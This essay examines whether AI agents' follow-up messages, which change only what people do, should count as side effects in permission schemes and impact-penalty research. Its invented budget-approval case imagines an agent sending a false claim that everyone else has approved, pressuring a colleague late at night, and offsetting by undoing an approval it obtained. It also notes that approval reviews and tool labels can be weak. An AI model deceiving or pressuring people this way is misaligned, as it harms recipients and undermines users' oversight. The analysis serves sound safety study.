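# Should AI follow-ups that change only what people do count as side effects?

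## What an AI follow-up is and how agents are given permission to act

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions through other programs, such as sending an email or editing a file, as well as to write text for its user. Developers and the organisations that buy agents sort these actions by risk, so that low-risk actions run at once and riskier ones wait for a person's approval. The sorting depends largely on whether an action only reads information or also changes something. Agents also write to people to remind them of a deadline or chase a late reply. Such a message can leave every document and account unchanged, yet someone may act differently because of it. Whether to count that influence when sorting actions is a practical question, because an action's risk class determines whether anyone reviews it before it happens.

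### Agents, tool calls and follow-ups

A chatbot answers questions and leaves any action to its user. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses the example of an email from a coworker to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can help word the reply, while an agent can in theory receive the email, work out a suitable reply and send it without further help.

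A language model by itself only produces text, so a developer who wants it to act has to connect it to tools. A tool is a function in ordinary software with a name, a short description and some blanks to fill in. An email tool, for example, has blanks for the address, subject line and body. To send an email, the model produces a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and fills in those blanks. A separate program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, such as a confirmation or an error. The model then continues from there, and a long task can take many such rounds.

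Agents' tools vary in what they can reach. OpenAI said ChatGPT agent had a web browser, a code interpreter, a terminal for running commands, and apps that gave access to data sources. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the company's newer agents, called dots, each have a cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. In every case, the model outputs a request and another program carries it out, and developers put their controls between those two steps.

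A follow-up is a message that an agent sends, unprompted or after an earlier message, to get a person to do something. For example, a note that an expense report is due tomorrow is a follow-up, but a reply to a question someone has just typed to the agent is not. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The recipient is the person who gets the follow-up, who may be the user or someone else.

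Follow-ups have become a selling point. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Tag, an agent that joins a company's channels in Slack, a workplace chat service. With its "ambient" setting on, it follows up on threads or tasks that have gone quiet (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026). Meta's Muse came out in September, and the company describes it as "always working with your goals and suggesting ideas" (quoted in Combs, *What is Meta's Muse AI agent?*, 2026). In OpenAI's demonstration of its dots later that month, a dot noticed its user working through dinner and suggested two meals to order. Claude Duet, which Anthropic calls a "proactive agent" (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026), followed in October. It sends its user a brief each morning and further messages when something needs attention. By December OpenAI had opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing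 dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

Most of these messages go to the user. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) set up a dot, typed nothing more and soon began to get notifications, which she found impressive. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger who likes the new agents, thinks unasked contact will make them succeed where earlier assistants failed, but that an agent which overdoes it will annoy people into turning it off. The risk of being turned off limits excessive contact only when the recipient is also the user, and agents already deal with other people. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a dot tested by the journalist Casey Newton turned down a radio show's request and answered a bookkeeper's questions. Those were replies rather than follow-ups, but Ortiz reports that OpenAI is working on dots that sit in on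 meetings and start follow-ups from them. A bookkeeper or colleague who tires of somebody else's agent usually can't turn it off.

### How a permission scheme sorts actions

A permission scheme is a set of rules that determines which actions an agent may take immediately, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. Nobody can write a separate rule for every email an agent might compose, so the rules apply to classes of action. Action classification sorts possible actions into those classes. If an action is put in the wrong class, the scheme applies the wrong rule to it, however careful the reviewers are.

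When the model produces a tool call, the surrounding software checks it against the rules before executing it. If the call belongs to a permitted class, the software executes it. If the rules bar the call, the software refuses it and tells the model so. Otherwise, the software holds the call for a person to review. Aerocall's *Approvals*, a small vendor's documentation, describes how a hold works. The agent pauses, and a request appears on a dashboard with the tool's name, the values filled in and the reason for the call. A person can then approve the request, reject it, edit the values or ask for changes, and the agent continues or stops depending on the response.

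The simplest way to sort actions is to separate reading from doing. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes app permissions as settings for when ChatGPT can read from a connected account and when it can act for the user. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record a similar split in the company's connector for Microsoft's office software. The connector started with search and reading. In July 2026 the company added "write tools" for sending email, managing calendars and editing files, which administrators must enable before anyone can use them. Keverenge notes that dots use read-only tools for the research they do in the background without a request.

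The reason for this split is that a mistaken search wastes a few seconds, whereas a mistaken deletion may be permanent. Reading still carries some risk, because an agent that has read a confidential file can leak it, and Anthropic built a separate check for this into Duet. But the distinction is easy to apply as a first step, because a developer can label each tool once, in advance, and the software never has to interpret the contents of each call.

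Human review is one of several possible checks on an agent's actions. Duet's actions go through a classifier, an automated filter meant to stop steps the user did not ask for. Muse has a companion agent called Sentinel, which helps ensure that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval, according to Schenck (2026) in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*. Users of dots can write their own rules that require approval for an action or block it. Employers also set limits. The shared agents in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), which can respond to messages and do other office work, operate within permissions that the organisation sets. A loose setting in one layer does not cancel a strict setting in another. For example, a user's app permissions cannot override the workspace's policies, according to OpenAI.

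Each action held for approval also takes up a person's attention, and an agent that asks about everything saves its user very little work. Designers of permission schemes therefore have good reason to require approval for few actions, which means deciding which ones an agent can safely take without asking.

### Two meanings of "side effect"

People who build agents and people who study their safety both talk about side effects, and they mean different things.

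To a programmer, a side effect is anything a piece of code does beyond returning a result. A function that adds two numbers and returns the sum has none. If it also writes the sum to a file, it has one, even if somebody wanted the file. *Approvals*, a documentation page from another small vendor, Han AI, applies this meaning to agents. Reading, searching and summarising need no approval because they have "no external side effect", while messaging an outsider does. From here on, *state change* means a side effect in the programmer's sense: any change an action makes to files, records or systems.

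In AI safety, a side effect is a change that an agent causes but that its task did not call for. Suppose a robot is told to carry a box across a room, and it knocks over and breaks a vase on the way. The broken vase is a side effect, but the box's new position is not, because moving the box was the task. From here on, *side effect* has only this meaning.

State changes and side effects overlap, but they are not the same. An agent that updates a price list on request makes a state change but causes no side effect. If it also deletes the backup copy without being asked, the deletion is both. A harder case is when an agent's message leads an engineer to leave an urgent repair half finished to answer it. The only change in any computer system is the added message, but the repair is late, which nobody asked for. Whether the delay is a side effect depends on whether one attributes it to the agent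 or to the engineer's own decision.

Every message changes some state, because it leaves a copy in the recipient's mailbox and usually another in the sender's sent items. These copies are trivial and much the same whatever the wording, so describing a follow-up as changing only what people do leaves them out.

### The budget-approval example

An invented case makes the problem concrete. A head of finance tells an agent to obtain six overdue budget approvals by Friday. The agent can read the budget records and send messages, and it can change nothing else. It cannot enter an approval itself, so it depends on the colleagues who owe them. One colleague does not respond, and the agent sends that person five messages:

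1. a plain reminder that the approval is overdue;
2. the same reminder again;
3. a reminder copied to the colleague's manager;
4. a message saying that everyone else has approved, which is false;
5. a message late at night saying that the team will suffer if the approval does not come.

The set-up is fairly ordinary. Anthropic advertises Claude Tag as able to follow up with people who have gone quiet. Anthropic also says that administrators of its enterprise plans can control individual tools, so an employer could plausibly let an agent read records and send mail but not use the tools that edit files.

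The five messages cause nearly identical state changes. Each is one call to the same tool and adds an item to one mailbox, except the third, which adds an item to two. If the colleague gives in and approves, it is the colleague who changes the budget record. The entry will look the same whether the colleague studied every line of the budget or approved it just to make the messages stop.

The case is harder to judge by side effects, because what counts as one depends on what the task called for. The head of finance wanted the approvals, so an approval by Friday is the intended result, but the instruction did not cover how to get it. The colleague may approve without checking the figures or drop more urgent work, and the manager may think poorly of someone who had a sound reason to wait. The colleague also now has a false belief about what everyone else did and has lost part of an evening.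 The head of finance did not ask for any of these effects, and they will not appear in the budget records.

The messages also differ in how they influence the reader. A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented in a way that shifts behaviour, without removing options or much changing the incentives to choose them. *Pressure* is influence that works by making the recipient worse off if they refuse or don't reply. *Manipulation* is influence that people regard as wrong because it tricks, bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though accounts of it differ. Some of the messages are harder to classify than they look. A second identical reminder might be a courtesy to a busy person or the start of an effort to pressure them. Copying a manager is routine in some offices and a threat in others. A rule against lying would prohibit the fourth message without any theory of influence, but it might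 not prohibit the third and fifth, which could be entirely true.

Should the permission scheme put all five messages in one class because they use the same tool and leave the same kind of trace, or should a message's likely effect on the colleague help decide whether it goes out at once, waits for the head of finance or is blocked? If influence counts, even the plain reminder could need approval, since its whole purpose is to change what the colleague does, and the head of finance could get too many requests. But a scheme that ignores influence treats the false claim and the midnight appeal the same as a polite note. Counting influence also means deciding whether to judge each message alone or the series together, because the second message is identical to the first except that it comes later.

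## How published permission schemes classify messages to people

Most published permission schemes would put the five budget messages in a single class, and in most products that class would not be the lowest. Several schemes require approval before an agent sends anything, even though a message edits no records. Schemes are more likely to treat messages as harmless when they go to the agent's own user, make recommendations, or are reminders sent repeatedly or under a standing permission.

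### The Model Context Protocol's four hints

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the application that runs the agent and calls them. Since March 2025, developers have been able to attach four true-or-false labels, called hints, to each tool. Clients use the hints mostly to decide whether to ask the user to confirm a call. The table applies them to a hypothetical "send reminder" tool, which emails a short text to any addresses the agent enters.

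| Hint | What it describes | Default | Accurate value for "send reminder" | What a client can do if the value is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool leaves its environment unchanged | false | false | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes destroy something and don't just add to it | true | false | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | A repeat call with the same inputs is safe | false | false | Retry after a failure |
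| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities | true | true | Treat whatever comes back as untrusted |

The reminder tool isn't read-only, because each call adds an item to somebody's mailbox, so a client has grounds to ask before sending. Under the second hint, however, the tool counts as non-destructive, because a reminder deletes nothing and the protocol's maintainers advise developers to mark additive tools that way. Tools are treated as destructive by default, so a reminder tool with no labels could trigger a warning, while the same tool with accurate labels would not. The maintainers give the example of a rule that no destructive tool may run without approval. If that were an employer's only rule, all five budget messages would go out without anyone approving them.

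Of the four, idempotentHint comes closest to dealing with repetition. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A second reminder leaves a second item in the mailbox, so the value is false. But the hint is meant to show a client whether it can safely retry a failed call. It sets no limit on deliberate repeats, and it covers only calls with the same inputs. The second budget message repeats the first exactly, but the other three have different wording or an extra addressee, so they count as new calls under this hint.

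An email tool that can reach anyone is clearly open-world. A tool that posts only in a company's own chat is harder to label, since "external" can mean outside the corporate network or merely outside the machine. In either case, openWorldHint is meant to flag information risks. Text from outside may contain instructions planted by an attacker, and an agent that has read private data and can write to outsiders may be tricked into sending that data out. A client could therefore block a reminder because the agent had just opened a confidential budget, but these risks would give it no reason to block one because the colleague had already received four.

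All four hints describe what a tool does to systems and data. A developer sets them when defining the tool, before any message exists, so they are the same for a courteous note and a false claim. They cannot record who the recipient is, how many messages came before or what the recipient would lose by saying no. When the maintainers reviewed the hints, developers had five open proposals for new labels or related features, most of them about trust, secrets and unsafe output. A working group also plans to discuss whether clients should evaluate some labels while the agent is running, which counting earlier messages would require.

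### Approval before sending

Commercial products are stricter about messages than the hints alone would require. ChatGPT's app permissions range from asking every time to allowing reads, then low-risk actions, then everything an app supports. OpenAI says that actions may get extra review if they involve other services, could reveal private data or are hard to reverse. Its first example is sending an email, message, comment or invitation, and later examples include editing files and making purchases.

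The guidance says only that these actions "may" need review, though, and it doesn't list which actions count as low-risk. A head of finance who chose the low-risk setting couldn't tell from the guidance whether a plain reminder to a colleague would need approval.

Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, the documentation for an agent called Work, is firmer. It divides functions into read-only tools, which retrieve information, and interactive tools, which create, update, delete, send or post. Work stops for approval before using an interactive tool on an outside system unless the user has authorised that function in advance. The same rule therefore applies to a Slack post to a teammate and an email to a customer. The company tells users to check the recipients, subject and content before they continue, and warns that they may be unable to stop an action once it has started. It advises keeping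 manual approval for deletions and broad edits in particular, but sending is also in the higher-risk group.

A scheme for banks reaches a similar result by grading actions according to how easily someone can reverse them. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose twelve classes:

| Class | Reversibility |
|---|---|
| Read or retrieve | Not applicable |
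| Analyse or compute | Not applicable |
| Draft for a person | Fully reversible |
| Recommend or route | Fully reversible |
| Write to internal records | Reversible |
| Submit or commit internally | Semi-reversible |
| External communication | Hard to reverse |
| Bounded transaction, such as blocking a card | Partially reversible |
| Move funds | Irreversible |
| Regulatory filing | Irreversible, with legal effect |
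| Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| Delegate to or create other agents | Amplifying |

External communication includes notifying a customer, contacting a third party and publishing. Once a customer has read a letter, the bank can't undo that the way it can unblock a card.

Published permission schemes hold much outbound mail for approval. The stated reasons are leaks, effects on other services and the difficulty of taking a message back. They don't include the risk that a message will pressure its reader into doing something. This omission matters less when a person reads the message before it goes out. A head of finance who sees the claim that everyone else has approved may know it is false and stop the message, whatever the reason for the hold. The omission matters more when the stated reasons barely apply. A reminder to a colleague leaks nothing to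 outsiders and doesn't commit the company to anything, so these schemes give little reason to hold it.

### Colleagues and recommendations

The twelve-class scheme has a class for external communication but none for internal communication, so it is unclear where a reminder to a colleague belongs. The reminder could count as a draft if a person sends it, or as an internal write if it is a comment on a ticket. Copying the colleague's manager might count as an escalation, which Hsu and colleagues list under "recommend or route", a class they rate fully reversible. They probably mean something else, such as passing a suspicious transaction to a senior reviewer, but a bank that applied the table literally could put the third budget message in one of the mildest classes.

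"Fully reversible" fairly describes a recommendation that nobody has acted on, because the agent can withdraw it. The label fits less well once someone has acted. If an agent recommends closing a fraud alert and an analyst closes it, withdrawing the recommendation won't reopen the alert. If the agent had closed the alert itself, the action would have been an internal commitment, which is only semi-reversible. The agent's action falls in a milder class because a person took the last step, even though the result is the same.

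Hsu and colleagues treat an action as carrying some risk even when a person must click to approve it. Considering actions alone, they rate an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval as riskier than a fully autonomous agent that only reads. Their scheme also has separate entries for effects on customers and markets and for the range of people affected. A bank could use those entries to record that an agent's recommendations reach thousands of customers, but the recommendations would stay in the same class.

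### Messages to the agent's own user

Permission schemes give the least detail about messages to the user. Mistral's Work often asks questions before it starts a task, such as which project to look at or how long a brief should be, and the user answers by picking from the options it offers. The approval procedure doesn't cover these questions, and Mistral AI encourages users to see them as a feature. A practical reason for the exemption is that a request for approval is itself a message to the user, so an agent that needed approval to contact its user could never ask for it.

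The exemption covers more when the agent starts the conversation. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, cites OpenAI's help pages for the read-only limit on dots' background research and reports that dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. The limit applies to how a dot looks for things to do, but the dot can still suggest what it finds to the user. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's example of a tester whose dot noticed he had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. His approval covered the invoice, but he only came to send it because the dot had brought it up.

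In that case the influence was surely welcome, and users have some control. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users choose what a dot does on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. Pausing an agent is a reasonable safeguard against nagging, which the user will notice. It protects less well against a series of suggestions that each seem helpful but together steer the user's spending or working hours in a direction they didn't choose.

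Some tasks that begin with a message to the user end up affecting other people. OpenAI's December announcement describes a dot that finds a lower price for a television and starts a refund request once the user approves. Another dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. The refund changes a record at a shop, while the new shifts work only if volunteers turn up at different times. The announcement mentions approval only for the refund, though a one-line example may leave out a step.

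### Standing permissions and repeated messages

Most products that ask users to approve every message also give them a way to stop being asked. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac read and send texts through Apple's Messages app. The user approves each message by default but can choose to always allow sending to a particular chat, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026). Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, a law firm's note for lawyers, also reports that OpenAI requires approval of the message and its recipients unless the user grants persistent permission.

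Limiting the permission to one chat prevents the agent from using it to text strangers, but does much less to limit follow-ups. A follow-up usually goes to someone the agent has already written to, who may be the person in that chat, and the permission doesn't restrict how many messages that person can receive without review.

The user gives permission to send messages, and the recipient has no part in that decision. The same is true of reading them. Sataua (2026) notes in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the person who installs the plugin must approve its access to old conversations, while the other people in them are never asked.

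In Mistral's scheme, choosing "Always allow" at a prompt authorises a function for the rest of the session, and a user can also switch the setting on for each function in advance. For a function that sends email, the description mentions no limit to one recipient or one kind of message. OpenAI is more restrictive in ordinary app permissions. It doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. Its standard account-wide menu also leaves out the option to allow all actions, though some individual apps may still offer it. An employee in a managed workspace would therefore have fewer ways to let an agent send unreviewed messages than someone using a personal account.

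Even without a standing permission, the schemes mostly classify each message separately. Mistral's "Continue" button approves one action, and Work will prompt the user again next time. OpenAI's approval card describes the app and the proposed action. The head of finance would see five such requests over the week, and the second would look like the first. Someone who remembered the earlier approvals might well refuse the fifth, but neither company's guidance makes the number of earlier messages a reason to move the next one into a higher class.

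Employers can add numerical limits. *Know Your Risks*, Stanford University's guidance for people who deploy agents there, recommends rate limits, and Hsu and colleagues' controls include caps on transaction speed and budgets for each session. A limit on messages per hour would stop an agent from flooding a department, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from sending one colleague a reminder every morning for three weeks unless the limit also counted messages to each person over a longer period.

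### Schemes that count influence

Stanford University's risk tiers explicitly take into account an agent's influence on decisions, along with its tools, autonomy and outside exposure. The lowest tier is for systems with features such as read-only tools, purely informational use and no contact with outsiders. A system that informs internal decisions using administrative or other sensitive data belongs in the moderate tier. An agent can therefore move up a tier because people rely on what it tells them, even if it never edits a record. Examples in the high tier include student admissions screening and support for financial aid decisions.

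Stanford would probably classify the budget agent as moderate risk, because it reads administrative data and prompts people to make decisions. Its owner would have to monitor it regularly, test its accuracy, and give people a way to send feedback and a way to reach a human. This differs from schemes that look only at what a tool changes. But the tier applies to the whole system, so it doesn't distinguish the first budget message from the fifth. The examples also suggest that Stanford is mainly worried about a wrong or biased answer shaping an official decision, but an agent could wear a colleague down even if all its information were accurate.

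Stanford also sorts agents by who receives their output. For an assistant that serves one person, the main risk Stanford names is data leaving the university. It does not mention what the assistant might lead that person to do. Agents that deal with outsiders must disclose that they are AI and have content filters, and Stanford recommends human approval for all external communications. It also advises obtaining informed consent from people an agent interacts with and letting them opt out. This advice comes closest to giving recipients some control, although Stanford lists it under data privacy and may mean only the use of their data.

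The idea of assessing an AI's influence on people is older than the current agents. The AI assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems appeared in English in 2023. One of its six dimensions for judging an AI application was autonomy and control, which covered whether people keep enough room to make their own decisions. Assessors used the catalogue to examine a whole application, not to decide whether a particular message could go out, so it mainly shows that a formal risk assessment can include influence on people.

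### Written rules and actual use

Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the message. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a bank may describe an agent as having a person approve every material action only if the approval records show real review, with reviewers taking time over requests and sometimes editing or rejecting them. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent belongs in a more autonomous tier regardless of its settings. Hsu and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless but incorrect action, intercepting it before it takes effect and recording whether anyone noticed. Their paper is a working draft, so it is better evidence of what careful classification would require than of what banks do.

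The Model Context Protocol's hints have a similar gap between design and use. They are optional, many servers leave them out, and a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Clients are supposed to distrust hints from untrusted servers, but the protocol's maintainers say that most clients trust any server the user chose to install and that none show the hints in approval prompts. About 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, which the maintainers consider the closest equivalent in a working product. Documents of this kind can't establish how often people grant standing permissions or how carefully they read a fifth reminder. Answering those questions would take user studies and deployment records.

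The maintainers report that some people building autonomous agents see approval prompts as friction and avoid them almost entirely. They rely instead on sandboxing, which confines an agent to an environment where it can do limited damage. Sandboxing is a sensible way to protect files and credentials, but it offers no comparable protection to a person outside the sandbox who acts on a message from the agent.

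## Whether an effect that passes through a person's choice is the agent's effect

A permission scheme that covers only files and accounts leaves out what a recipient does after reading a message. One defence is that the recipient chose to act, so the result belongs to the recipient. AI safety researchers faced the same issue when they tried to define mathematically which changes an agent should avoid. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for much longer about when one person answers for what another freely does. Both lines of thought apply to the five budget messages, though neither was developed for reminder emails.

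### Side effects as a penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to maximise a numerical score called the reward. If only moving the box earns reward, breaking the vase doesn't lower the score. A designer can subtract points for broken vases but can't list everything else the robot might damage.

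They therefore suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. Researchers later proposed many versions, most of which fit a formula given by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline state is how the world would be under some default, such as the agent doing nothing. The function d measures how far the actual world is from that baseline, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much that distance counts against the task.

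The formula has no list of intended effects, so the penalty's weight has to separate them from side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase with an omelette. An agent can go around the vase by taking a few extra steps, so a modest penalty is enough to make it do so. It can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, but the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs.

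Suppose, using invented numbers, that an approval is worth 10 points to the budget agent. A plain reminder succeeds half the time and disturbs the colleague by a distance of 1. Falsely claiming that everyone else has approved succeeds nine times in ten, with a distance of 3. If the weight λ is 1, the lie scores 9 − 3 = 6 and the reminder 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent lies. If λ is 3, the reminder scores 2 and the lie 0, so the agent sends the reminder. If λ is 6, both score below zero and the agent sends nothing. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can turn an agent that does nothing into one that behaves unsafely.

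Amodei and colleagues thought systems that only make recommendations to people had relatively limited potential for harm, compared with systems that directly control things like industrial machinery. A follow-up is only text, like a recommendation, but it is meant to get a particular person to act, and that person may not have asked for advice.

### How the baseline treats a recipient's response

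The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, so every later change counts, whoever made it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a gridworld, a toy map of squares, that represented a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent did not need to touch the dish, but under two of the three measures of distance from the baseline, it learned to take it off the belt because the person eating it would have counted as a change. An office agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop colleagues from editing their own budgets.

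A second option, the inaction baseline, is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. A colleague's response counts as the agent's effect if the colleague would have done something else without the messages. An approval rushed through on Thursday counts if the colleague would otherwise have read the budget first, but a missed deadline doesn't count if the colleague would have missed it anyway. As Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) explain in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, what happens by default can be bad, but the agent did not cause it.

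The inaction baseline has a flaw called offsetting. In another test, an agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. With some distance measures, the agent then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. In the budget example, an offsetting agent would obtain an approval, collect its reward and then talk the colleague into withdrawing the approval. Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to designers who reward finishing a task but assign no value to the consequences that made the task worth doing.

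In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. They wanted it to prevent offsetting and to allow for the responses of others, including humans. By the time the colleague approves, the agent has already sent the message, so the approval is part of what would happen even if the agent now did nothing. The response therefore isn't penalized unless the designer adds a forecast of what would follow from each alternative. With a good forecast, the expected response counts toward the penalty when the agent sends the message.

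Even with a forecast, the stepwise baseline takes past effects as given. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce that penalty. Similarly, once the budget agent has sent its false claim, the colleague's mistaken belief is part of the baseline, so correcting it does not reduce the agent's penalty. Under the inaction baseline, a correction would reduce the penalty, because the colleague would never have held that belief if the agent had stayed silent. When the agent sends repeated messages, the stepwise baseline measures only what the fifth message adds to a week that already contains four, while the inaction baseline compares five messages with none.

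*Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a trade-off behind these choices. An agent held responsible for everything people do in response to it has a reason to stop them from doing anything, while an agent held responsible for none of it can avoid penalties by getting people to do the damage. One commenter doubted that the first agent would stop people from acting, because immobilising them is itself a large effect and the penalty might instead teach the agent to avoid undue influence. The post's author came to doubt that any concise formula could separate coercion from a free decision without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. The third budget message supports that doubt, because copying in a manager can be a courtesy or a threat even when the recipients and wording are the same.

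Distance also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that minimises the mass of its waste and therefore picks a reaction whose waste is mostly toxic. A reminder may change more if it leads a colleague to find a serious error in the budget than if the colleague ignores it, but that change is welcome. Amodei and colleagues had already observed that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, and they saw the real goal as avoiding harm to other people's interests.

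The early distance measures did not measure those interests directly. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, averages how much harder it has become for the agent to reach each possible state of the world. Turner and colleagues' measure adds up the changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Breaking a vase affects both measures, because the agent can no longer do anything that needs the vase. But if a colleague's evening is ruined, the agent may still be able to do everything it could before.

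### Effects on what other people can do

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) change the penalty to reflect other people's prospects. They train one agent, and other agents, which may stand for people, act after it has finished. A value function V gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onwards. Because the trained agent can't be sure what others want, it uses several possible value functions, each with a probability P(V).

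Before the last step, the agent's reward is α₁ × r₁, where r₁ is the ordinary task reward. On the last step it becomes:

α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × F

Here γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards worth less, and F measures how well off the others are. The two "caring coefficients", α₁ and α₂, set the weight of the agent's own task and of everybody else's prospects. With s₀ as the starting state and s′ as the final one, F can take three forms:

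- **Expected return:** F = Σ P(V) × V(s′), the average of what others can expect.
- **Worst case:** F = the lowest V(s′) among the value functions that have any chance of being right.
- **Losses only:** F = Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), which gives no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the expected-return form in a gridworld kitchen. They compared it with an ordinary reward and with a version of Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method in which the agent considers only tasks it might later do there itself. Each cell in the table shows the acting agent's extra steps, followed by the next agent's.

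| Scenario | Ordinary reward | Own future tasks | Others' future tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next agent has an allergy | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next agent is shorter | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next agent needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut scenario, an agent that considers only its own future use of the kitchen cleans up but doesn't disinfect, because it has no allergy. Similarly, an agent that judged the midnight budget message by its own needs would see nothing wrong with it, because software can read a message at any hour without inconvenience.

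More consideration did not always give better results. In a larger gridworld, a little caring led the first agent to return a shared key, which took it little effort and helped the second agent a great deal. As the caring coefficient rose, the first agent began hauling materials for the second, and their average reward fell. In another test, an agent that cared strongly about one neighbour's garden built a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

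Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could harm others if it wrongly estimates what they want. The agent may also avoid finishing its task so that it never faces the final penalty, and different people's rewards have no common scale. The experiments are also a limited guide to follow-ups, because the other agents act only after the first has finished and choose their actions by fixed rules. The budget agent's colleague responds during the task, and the agent can adjust its next message to the reply. Fixed rules also exclude influence that changes what a person wants or how they decide.

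### Effects on what people believe

The false fourth message has its effect by changing what someone believes. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) define an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not explicitly specify. An agent can create a false belief by stating a falsehood, by doing something that others misinterpret, or by secretly changing the world so that a true belief becomes out of date. It can also leave people ignorant, for example by moving their things. Even a true belief can lead to harm. In one of their examples, a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open, so he goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease.

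Their formula keeps the structure of the earlier one but adds the person's history of observations, h. On the last step the agent receives:

α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × E[V(h, s′)]

E is the average over the value functions the person might have. The history matters because people act on what they have seen, which may differ from how things are. The budget records are in the same state after a plain reminder as after the false claim, but the colleague has read something different in each case and may act differently.

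In the tests, a robot cooks a meal and then a person comes in to use the kitchen. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and didn't see what the robot did. The table shows how much the person's reward changes under each of three ways of training the robot.

| Test | Ordinary reward | Assumes the person sees everything | Tracks what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: person looks for the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
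| B: person looks for the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C: as A, but checks only one cupboard | Cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor with a warning sign | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| E: out-of-date food in a cupboard | −8 | −8 | 0 |

In the first three tests, the robot that tracked what the person had seen put everything back where the person expected to find it, which lowered its own score by four points. In test D it walked around the warning sign, while the other two robots knocked it over and the person slipped. In test E it closed a cupboard door. When the other two left the door open, the person saw the food inside, ate it and got sick. A ban on false statements would not have prevented that harm, because the person was right that there was food in the cupboard.

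The method penalises a false belief only if the belief lowers the reward the person can expect. This matters for the fourth message, because the agent receives no penalty if the colleague believes the lie, approves a sound budget and suffers no harm. Klassen and colleagues recognise this gap and say that designers might want to penalise false beliefs in themselves, which would require an explicit model of what people believe. They wrote the person's possible policies by hand for these tests, and note that a realistic setting would involve many people whose aims may conflict.

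These results come from small grids and agents that learned a single task. Today's follow-ups come from language models that take instructions in words. *HarvestBench* (2026) extends the older research to such models by measuring whether they will spend fuel in a game to avoid killing animals that the task never mentions. It tests a model's choices and adds no penalty to its training.

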